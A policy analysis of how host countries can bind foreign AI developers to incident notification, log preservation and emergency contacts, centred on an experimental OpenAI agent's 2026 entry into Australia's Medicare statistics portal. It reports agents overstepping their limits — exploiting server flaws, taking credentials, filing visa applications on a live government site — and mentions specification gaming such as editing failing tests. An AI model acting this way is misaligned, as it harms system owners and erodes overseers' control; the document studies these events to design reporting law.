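# Incident notification, log preservation and emergency contacts: how host countries can bind foreign AI developers

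## The Medicare portal incident and the four duties it brought into question

A government can require companies that develop advanced AI to report incidents, preserve logs and name emergency contacts, so that it learns when one of their systems has done something harmful and can find out how. Airlines, banks and makers of medical devices have worked under comparable rules for decades. For AI the rules are new, and they are hard to enforce because many of the companies that train the most capable models are in the United States, while their models can reach computers everywhere. The host country is the one whose systems, users or territory an incident affects, or in which a foreign developer does business. The home country is where the developer is based and keeps most of its staff, assets and records. A host country may have good reason to want answers from a developer but no obvious way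 to get them.

In June 2026, an experimental model belonging to OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI had discovered this by August. In September, it told the agency that runs the portal by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

### Developers, agents and logs

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law that uses the term defines it differently. The Australian government has so far offered only a description, "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the eventual test could depend on the computing power used in training, a model's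 capabilities, revenue or some other measure.

An agent is an AI model that acts in steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model receives a task in text and produces an instruction, such as to open a web page. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next instruction. This loop repeats until there is an answer or the run ends. The agent log records the instructions the agent received, the text it produced, every tool call and the network traffic.

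The owner of a website that an agent visits also has a log, but it typically shows just that a request came from some address at some time. Only the developer, or whoever runs the agent, has evidence of which model sent the request, what task the model was working on, and where else it went that day.

The Medicare case was an example of misaligned behaviour, the term developers use for actions by a model that its developer or user did not intend or authorise. It was also an agentic cyber incident, which is misaligned behaviour involving unauthorised access to a computer system or interference with one.

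### From June to September 2026

The fullest chronology comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November 2026 after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, went through them day by day.

OpenAI gives its models research questions of the kind users might ask, and this one was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. The model was internal, not intended for release, and ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

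The agent tried and failed to access non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal health statistics body. Then, at around four or five in the morning of Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time, it exploited a weakness in Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public files. Other sources, including Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* and the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page, date the entry to 18 June. Both dates are right because it was late morning on Thursday 18 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, which is 17 hours behind eastern Australia in June.

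OpenAI found the entry only in hindsight. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, and the company began going back over earlier training and evaluation runs, billions of them, to look for other victims. Its security team had documented the Medicare entry by 12 August. (Cybernews gives 11 August, possibly the same time-zone effect.)

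OpenAI sent the email at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, Australian time. In it the company described "a security vulnerability" in the portal, recommended that the responsible team investigate, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* makes fun of the email's tone and its sign-off, "Best,". The framing matters more, because OpenAI reported the flaw as an outside researcher would report a bug he had come across, even though its own model had found the flaw by using it.

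Security staff at Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. They reached the email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and validation started on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weak points. Staff escalated the incident but rated its impact "low". The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5.26pm that day, and Services Australia took the portal offline at 6pm.

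The Directorate approached OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September. The next day it helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for 22 September. On Saturday 19 September Gallagher's staff told the offices of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, his deputy Richard Marles and several other ministers about the incident. The National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that opened early in 2026, also heard about it that day. Albanese made the matter public on Wednesday 23 September, as Smalley and Greig reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

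The Prime Minister's office was told 92 days after the entry into the portal. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had not yet found the event in its own records. For the next 29, it knew but told nobody in Australia. The last nine passed inside the Australian government. A notification deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would have shortened only the 29 days. Shortening the 54 requires logs and someone who reads them, while shortening the nine requires a proper contact point for the warning and someone on duty to receive it.

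The nine days also show why telling a government is separate from telling the public. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff noticed press reports that OpenAI was promising to publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve. Garrett McDonald, chief information security officer at Services Australia, replied that he would contact the company, and later texted that he would ask it to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. At that point neither the Prime Minister's office nor the AI Safety Institute knew about the breach.

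### What the agents reached

No source reports that the agent obtained anyone's medical records, but OpenAI's account of the details changed. In its September email, OpenAI reported that the model had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It said its review had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its public statement of 28 September, as reproduced by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. On 18 September, between the email and the statement, officials sent the minister, Gallagher, a written submission that matched the email on credentials, although they had been examining Services Australia's own logs to test whether the model had done only what OpenAI described.

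OpenAI's statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), opens with an apology and refers to more than one website. IT-Online's reproduction names four bodies. OpenAI later added a fifth, the New South Wales parks service, as ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported on 2 October.

| Body | What the agents did, on OpenAI's account | What OpenAI reports they did not reach |
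|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Ran commands; retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; wrote files | Individual patient or client records |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime-mapping tool, which returned configuration, job logs and website metadata | Crime records of individuals |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics | Individual medical records, identifiable survey responses |
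| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded aggregate statistics that appear to have been public; failed to get past access controls | Individual medical records |
| NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service | Queried a fire-history service beyond its intended use and gathered unpublished summary statistics | Personal information, in the results OpenAI reviewed |

The five events differ in kind. In the Medicare case, an agent ran commands on a government server. In the Victorian case, OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the material should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's access policies. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, no defences failed, and Marles described the interactions as "entirely normal". Yet according to Cybernews, Australia's public broadcaster later reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different tactics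 to reach the Institute's data. The case for notifying a government is less clear for a week of failed attempts than for the Medicare entry.

In the parks case, OpenAI became aware of the incident on Tuesday 29 September, spent 48 hours on a technical and legal review, and told the Australian Signals Directorate on 1 October. Notification took two days, compared with 29 in the Medicare case. No new law had come into force between the two cases, but the Prime Minister had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the matter had become national news.

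### What the companies told parliament

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a parliamentary inquiry. He had travelled from the United States and began with an apology, The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

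According to Information Age, Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations concerned. He conceded that this was the wrong call and that it is better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach of the government system "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. The company had disclosed the week before that it was using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data, on some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon said the review had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public.

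Anthropic appeared by video link. During testing, its models had entered the systems of three organisations that it has not named. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had looked for unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems and found none. Outsiders can do little to check this because the logs they would need belong to Anthropic. Orr also said that if the company did detect misaligned activity, it would notify the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

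Both men's accounts left the timing to the company. Kwon described a company that chose to wait and now regrets it, and Orr described one that would choose to be quick. The officials handling the breach did not see it as a regulatory matter either, and advised Gallagher in the submission of 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. There is no reason to think them insincere, but it is easy to support a requirement before anyone has specified the deadline, the threshold or the penalty.

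### The four duties

Notification means telling a named authority, or the affected organisation, about an incident. The affected organisation is the one whose system or data somebody entered, damaged or exposed. A notification law has to specify which events count, who must be told, how soon, and what the notice must contain. In the Medicare case, OpenAI decided all of this itself, including which inbox to use.

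The duty to keep logs covers two obligations. Retention means routinely keeping records for a set time, before anyone knows of an incident. Preservation means freezing particular records, unaltered, once somebody knows of or suspects an incident. The June entry came to light because records of the run still existed eight weeks later. If OpenAI had routinely deleted the logs of internal runs after 30 days, its August review would have found nothing to report, and even a strict notification law would have had no effect. The duty to keep logs therefore comes before the others in practice, though it gets less attention. Abigail Boyd, a Greens politician, made a related complaint to Cybernews, objecting to relying on companies to take "enough care to notice" what their products were doing.

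Supporting an investigation means answering the authorities' questions, handing over records and making the people who understand them available. OpenAI offered evidence "as available" in its email, and Services Australia and the Signals Directorate spoke to the company over the following days. Such an offer, even if genuine, can leave the developer to decide which logs exist, which are relevant and when the call takes place. In the case of the credentials, Services Australia could examine its own server's logs, but it needed OpenAI's to learn what the model had extracted and what happened to it afterwards.

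The duty to name contacts is probably the easiest of the four to meet. It requires a developer to designate people in advance whom a government can reach at any hour in an emergency, and who have the authority to act, for instance by stopping a run. It makes little sense unless the government does the same. In September 2026, contact was slow in both directions. OpenAI wrote to an address for the general public, and the agency read the message a day and a half later, even though its security operations centre works around the clock. The Signals Directorate started with the company's local office and waited days for a scheduled call with the team that knew the facts. These delays did little damage because the agent's run was long over, but they could have done a great deal if an agent had still been active on a government network.

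### What Australia has proposed

The Australian government was already planning AI legislation before it learned of the incident. In July 2026, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, it promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legal obligations for large data centres on power supply, grid costs and water. A new Office of AI, which opened on 15 July, was made responsible for designing and legislating the standards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page describes the office's work in terms of data centres, AI training in Australia and copyright. Rules on incidents will therefore be part of legislation that the government first presented largely as a matter of infrastructure.

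The day after Albanese disclosed the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened a Rapid Review. The department's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, lists five subjects: reporting requirements; governance and information-sharing within the Commonwealth; the obligations of AI firms, including notification and cooperation during incidents; the adequacy of existing laws and penalties; and the strength of the government's own networks. The department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Because all four had some part in the events of September, the review had good access to the facts but was less independent than an outside inquiry would have been.

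On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not released the full report, which Albanese put down to national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The same day he and three ministers announced that the AI Standards would also contain mandatory safety and security protections. In Piper Alderman's summary, frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia would have to:

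- maintain security controls through all stages of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these obligations with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

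That list names only one of the four duties, notification. One could read log-keeping into security controls, and some help for investigators into independent evaluation, but evaluating a model is different from reconstructing what one agent did on a given morning in June. The list does not include named contacts, although the terms of reference had raised cooperation during incidents. Drafting may fill these gaps. If it doesn't, a company could satisfy a notification rule by sending an email much like the one of 10 September, but earlier.

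None of this is law, and as of early December 2026 the government had published no draft bill. It expected to announce details of the Standards by the end of the year and introduce them to parliament in 2027. No one has tested whether existing law already covered the June events. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report carried by HeadTopics, asserts that the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police said only that they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation.

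The government has also committed to less than its acceptance suggests, because under several of the 18 recommendations it need only consider or explore measures. For example, it would consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents, and explore protections for companies that report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses (events that could have caused a reportable harm but did not). It would also consider criminal law reform, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. Ministers have gone further on notification, where their own announcement promises a mandatory rule, but they have not committed to adopting the other measures.

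The Joint Select Committee cannot bind anyone, but its report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, is more detailed than the government's plan. Each of the six obligations reflects a recommendation the committee had already made in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. The final report contains 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports, active risk monitoring and independent auditing of frontier developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants limited-use protection, which restricts how authorities may use reported information against the company that reported it, and evaluators embedded in the laboratories.

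One of its suggestions is that developers that train their models offshore could meet the evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. The government has not adopted this recommendation in its announcement. Ministers also have not settled how fast "rapidly" is or what counts as an "incident".

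## What counts as a reportable incident when no personal data is involved

A reporting law needs a trigger, the set of facts that requires a company to report an event. Existing laws use the exposure of personal data, the disruption of an important service, serious harm, or dangerous behaviour by a model. The Medicare entry is a useful test case because it was plainly an intrusion but, as far as anyone has found, exposed no patient's records. Albanese called it "minor" as a matter of personal privacy but still a serious issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The comparison below treats each of these laws as if it applied in Australia.

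### Exposure of personal data

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, Part IIIC of the Privacy Act 1988, requires organisations to tell the privacy regulator and the people concerned about an "eligible data breach". In its basic form, an eligible data breach has three elements. The organisation must hold personal information, someone must gain unauthorised access to it, and a reasonable person must conclude that "serious harm" to at least one of the people it describes is likely. (Unauthorised disclosure and some losses of data count too.)

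The scheme did not cover the event, although OpenAI's agent certainly had unauthorised access. Personal information is information about an identified or reasonably identifiable person, and program files, settings and aggregate statistics are not normally about any particular person. Without such a person, the question of serious harm does not arise.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to" outcomes such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it. Personal data includes an account name that identifies an employee. OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among what the model retrieved. If one of them included somebody's name, a European agency would have had a personal data breach. It would still not have had to notify the regulator if the breach was "unlikely to result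 in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms, which fairly describes the exposure of a server password that staff change promptly.

Under both laws the main duty falls on the organisation that holds the data. In this case that was Services Australia, which did not know about the incident until OpenAI wrote to it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as welcoming laws requiring them to report "data breaches" by their agents. If parliament defined that phrase as privacy law does, the new duty would not cover the Medicare entry that prompted it.

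### Disruption of a listed service

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators of certain Australian assets to report cyber security incidents, which it already defines to include unauthorised access to computer data. Operators must report an incident if it has a "significant impact" on the asset's availability or, at a lower threshold, a "relevant impact", which can be a loss of confidentiality or integrity. The agent read non-public files and, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), wrote files to an internal server, which would meet the lower threshold.

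The Act has a workable definition of what happened in June, but it applies only to a list of assets that excludes the systems involved. In health care, the Act covers hospitals with general intensive care units. A statistics website run by a government agency belongs to none of the Act's asset classes, although a commercial data centre that stores government data can belong to one.

The EU's counterpart is the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 law on the security of networks and information systems. It covers central government bodies, so it would normally apply to a European equivalent of Services Australia. These bodies must report an incident that has caused, or "is capable of causing", severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether this incident would qualify. The agent disrupted nothing, and the portal went offline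 only when officials switched it off in September, but an agent that can run commands on a server is probably capable of disrupting it.

NIS2 also defines a near miss, roughly an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not happen. Reporting near misses is voluntary.

### Severity of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it brings about, even indirectly, one of four results:

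- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) must track these incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these providers. The Medicare entry led to none of the four harms. Nobody was hurt, the portal was neither critical nor irreversibly disrupted, and because no personal data was involved, the most obvious breach of fundamental rights did not occur. Copying some files and leaving others behind is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

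The much larger attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since the attack arguably produced none of the listed results. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding, and a company facing a fine could reasonably rely on the text of the Act instead.

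The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has terms that fit the June events better. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an "AI incident" by a similar list of harms, but adds the "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Medicare entry was at least a hazard. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an event, so that reports from different countries would be comparable. Australia could adopt these criteria, but it would still have to decide which events companies must report, because the framework sets no legal threshold.

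### Dangerous behaviour by a model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest in subject matter. It obliges frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
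- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in property damage.

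What happened in June does not meet the statute's definition of "loss of control", which requires death or injury, even though the phrase itself seems to fit. Nobody stole the weights, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the provision on deception can apply without actual harm, but OpenAI has described an agent that got around a government's access blocks, not one that deceived OpenAI. Even if the agent had deceived OpenAI, someone would have to connect the deception to a catastrophe on the scale the statute specifies.

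New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 with essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. California officials reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly than California's law does. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that broke into a server after being asked for published statistics would have met the first condition, but whether it met the second would have been open to argument. When Governor Kathy Hochul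 signed the bill, she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought the wording into line with California's.

California may now move in the other direction and expand safety incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include this change, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

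### Misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents

Recommendation 3 of Australia's Rapid Review asks the government to consider mandatory reporting, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Medicare entry fits both descriptions, neither of which depends on the type of data or the amount of harm.

However, the published recommendations do not define either term, and "misaligned behaviour" could cover a great deal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) warned in August of "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. A coding agent does this when it edits a failing test so that a broken program appears to pass. Such cases are worth researchers' attention, but a government does not need a notice of each one. If a statute uses the phrase, it will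 need to limit it, most naturally to behaviour that affects people or systems outside the developer's own test environment.

| Test | Elements | Medicare facts | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Unauthorised access to personal information; serious harm likely | Access, but no personal information found | No |
| GDPR | Security breach affecting personal data; risk to people | No patient data; a named credential might count | Probably not |
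| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Cyber incident with an impact on a listed asset | Incident and impact, but no listed asset | No |
| NIS2 | Incident at a listed body that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Listed type of body; no disruption, but the agent could run commands | Arguable |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | AI incident leading to one of four serious results | None of the four | No |
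| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer with catastrophic potential | None reported | No |
| Rapid Review, Recommendation 3 | Misaligned behaviour or an agentic cyber incident | Both | Yes, if parliament enacts it |

### Models that nobody has released

Privacy and infrastructure laws apply even though the model that entered the portal was internal, because they define an incident by what happened to the data or the service, regardless of whether the intruder was a person, a product or a prototype. Whether the model has been released matters only under laws about AI.

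In the EU, it is hard to require incident reports about a model that has not been released. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The Act's explanatory recitals add that a model used only for internal processes does not normally count as being on the market, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that people's rights are unaffected. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Act's duties on systemic risk are supposed to cover that whole life. Those duties could therefore apply to an unreleased model if it later reaches customers, or if regulators can treat it as a version of one that already has. The argument is much weaker for a model that the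 developer never intends to sell. The Hugging Face attack also began in a testing environment, so the AI Office's investigation may show how far the office thinks its powers extend.

SB 53 avoids the problem by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on. The definition applies whether or not the model has been released. Large developers must even send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers models that are still inside the laboratory, but almost nothing that has gone wrong there is reportable, because nobody died.

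Exempting unreleased models or testing would exclude most of the known incidents. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents happened during training or evaluation, as did the intrusions into three organisations that Anthropic has disclosed. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Incidents happen at these stages because developers run experimental models with fewer safeguards, on tasks chosen to test their limits, sometimes with a live internet connection.

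GovAI therefore recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on pre-release training and the absence of mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps. The Australian announcement mentions "all stages of development and deployment", but Piper Alderman's summary applies those words to the duty to maintain security controls and not to the duty to notify. Unless the drafters add them to the duty to notify, a company could argue that an incident during training is a security failure that it must prevent but need not report.

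### Harder cases

Under a strict access test, an agent's failed attempt to get into a system, like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, is not reportable. Yet the attempt is as much evidence about the model as a successful entry would be, since the difference lay in the quality of the Institute's defences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats how far a risk has materialised as a separate design choice from the type of incident. The international rules on air accident investigation have long defined a "serious incident" as one with a high probability of an accident, whereas under the EU AI Act the harm has to have happened.

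GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. The British committee also considers their absence a weakness, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Australia's Rapid Review takes a more cautious approach, with protections that would encourage companies to report near misses but not require them to.

A mandatory rule would need a sensible threshold. When the developer's own barrier stops an agent from leaving its test environment, the safeguard has worked, and this may happen so often in training that individual reports would be useless. But if the agent gets out and only a third party's defences stop it, the developer's safeguards have failed and someone else has had to deal with the result. The week of failed attempts at the Institute is an example of this second case and seems worth reporting, perhaps as one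 event with a count.

Files exposed by mistake are harder to classify, as in the Victorian case, where an agent used an exposed access key. Australian law has two relevant tests. Under the infrastructure Act, access is unauthorised if the person was not entitled to it, which depends on the owner's intentions. The Criminal Code's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data depends on whether the data was behind an "access control system". The second test is more practical for a reporting rule because the developer can check the agent's log for whether it passed an access control. An agent that uses a key nobody issued to it has passed one, wherever it found the key. Opening an unprotected public link does not count, even if the owner never meant the file to be public. On that reading the Victorian incident is reportable, and the owner can work out afterwards what should have been public.

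The definition of a reportable incident should depend on which computers received the agent's requests, because an agent in a simulation may reach a real system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model it was testing was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. If an agent attacks a fictional company on a closed network, the result belongs in a safety evaluation, but an exemption for "testing" or "simulated activity" should not cover requests that reach a real system.

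Sometimes someone other than the developer runs the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a cyber security challenge 122 times, using several companies' models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber misuse filters disabled. A law that covered only agents run by the developer would exclude all 19. California's wording is better here because it covers critical safety incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, whoever is using them.

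A customer may also tell an agent to break into a computer system. The agent is then doing what its user intended, so the break-in is an "agentic cyber incident" but not "misaligned behaviour". This is a reason to keep both terms in an Australian statute, even though they overlap completely in the Medicare case.

Finally, an agent may find a vulnerability and not use it. No existing test in the table covers this, and probably none should. The system's owner needs to know, but a regulator that collected every flaw found by every model would hold a long list of ways into unrepaired systems. The Rapid Review again suggests protections for those who report vulnerabilities, which seems right. But the law must make clear that a flaw is no longer just a vulnerability once an agent has used it. Otherwise a company could report a break-in as a security tip, as OpenAI did in September.

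### Unauthorised access as the only trigger

These cases suggest a simpler rule, under which a developer must report whenever its model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system.

1. An organisation needs to know that an intruder got in so that it can close the hole and check its records, whatever the intruder read.
2. It often cannot find out by itself.
3. The developer can usually see from its logs that an agent got past a restriction, but it cannot reliably judge the harm.
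4. The harm in one case is a poor measure of the danger in the next.
5. Therefore the trigger should be the access, regardless of the type of data or the amount of harm.

The Medicare case supports the points about detection and judging harm. Services Australia learned of the entry only from OpenAI, which took almost a month to write to the agency and later changed its account of the credentials. The claim about future danger is an inference, though a modest one. The agent was looking for a figure on skin medicines and exploited a weakness it encountered, and nothing known about the run suggests that it would have stopped at a server holding patient files.

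Legislators could also adapt the concept from criminal law, but they should not copy it whole. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that an AI system acting by itself leaves no clear responsible party. A duty to report can drop the requirement of intent, because its purpose is to inform the people who need the information, and they need it just as much after an accident.

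The obvious objection is that such a rule would flood the authorities. Agents make vast numbers of requests, many websites have careless settings, and a cautious company would report everything, so officials would miss the important notice among hundreds of trivial ones. This worry is plausible, since they took five days to escalate OpenAI's single email.

The numbers so far are manageable. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide by early October, while the Australian privacy regulator received 1,113 data breach notifications in 2024. But OpenAI's count covers only one company, and mostly its internal runs. Customers' agents could add far more, and nobody has published a comparable count for them.

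Tiers would deal with much of the remaining problem. Companies could have to report urgently when an agent is still active, has run commands, has changed files or has taken credentials. An entry in which the agent only read files could require a short standard notice, and failed attempts could go into a periodic summary. The infrastructure Act already separates incidents by impact in a similar way. Critics can fairly object that companies would again have to judge severity, which the simple trigger was meant to avoid. But a company that underestimated an incident would still file a report, though in the wrong tier, and an official could ask questions about it, whereas under a harm threshold the company would report nothing.

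The visa applications are harder to cover. The State Department's form was open to the public, so the model bypassed no access controls, and a rule about access alone would not apply even though the model repeatedly filed false paperwork with a foreign government. Legislators could add a second trigger for unauthorised acts on live outside systems. The Australian parliamentary committee's wording may be better. According to Piper Alderman's account of its final report, companies would have to give the authorities information about "potential unauthorised activity". "Activity" is broad enough to include the visa forms, and "potential" would let a company report before it has finished working out what its agent did.

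## Who must report, to whom and how soon

Breach laws usually require the affected organisation to report. Under the GDPR this is whoever controls the data, and under NIS2 and Australia's infrastructure Act it is whoever runs the service. This is sensible because the typical intruder is a criminal who won't report the breach, while the affected organisation is within reach of the law and knows what was on its server.

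Requiring the affected organisation to report an incident only works if it finds out about it. Services Australia did not notice the entry by OpenAI's agent for almost twelve weeks, until OpenAI wrote to it. The agent had sent its instructions through the portal's public interface, which needed no account or password, so there was no stolen login to raise suspicion. OpenAI, however, had a security team and a record of what its agent had done, so it could have filed a report.

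### The developer, the affected organisation or both

A reporting duty on the developer would have suited the Medicare case but would have been slower in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* mentions an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, which OpenAI acknowledged only after outsiders made it public.

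Either the developer or the owner of the affected system can learn of an incident first, so a law that binds only one of them will miss some incidents. They also know different things, since the developer has the agent's log, while the owner can tell what the files were for and whether the settings the agent copied would help someone get into other systems.

If both developers and victims must report, an authority will sometimes receive two reports of one incident, but matching them is little work for an official. The burden on victims is a more serious objection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. It would be absurd to fine the owner of a dormant website for failing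 to report that. Parliament could require reports from every frontier developer, but only from those victims that already report cyber incidents and from government agencies, such as Services Australia, that the infrastructure Act leaves out.

When a customer runs an agent, the customer may hold the best evidence of an incident. The European Commission has drafted guidance on a similar problem for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a company that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities within 24 hours. If it cannot reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes over the provider's duties. An Australian law could require notice in both directions, so that a developer that notices a break-in on its own servers must also tell the customer. Two-way notice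 would not help with models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer never sees those runs, so the duty there has to rest on whoever runs the agent.

A statute must also identify the right company within a corporate group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU's code of practice. An Australian law that named only "OpenAI" would leave room for dispute over which subsidiary had missed the deadline.

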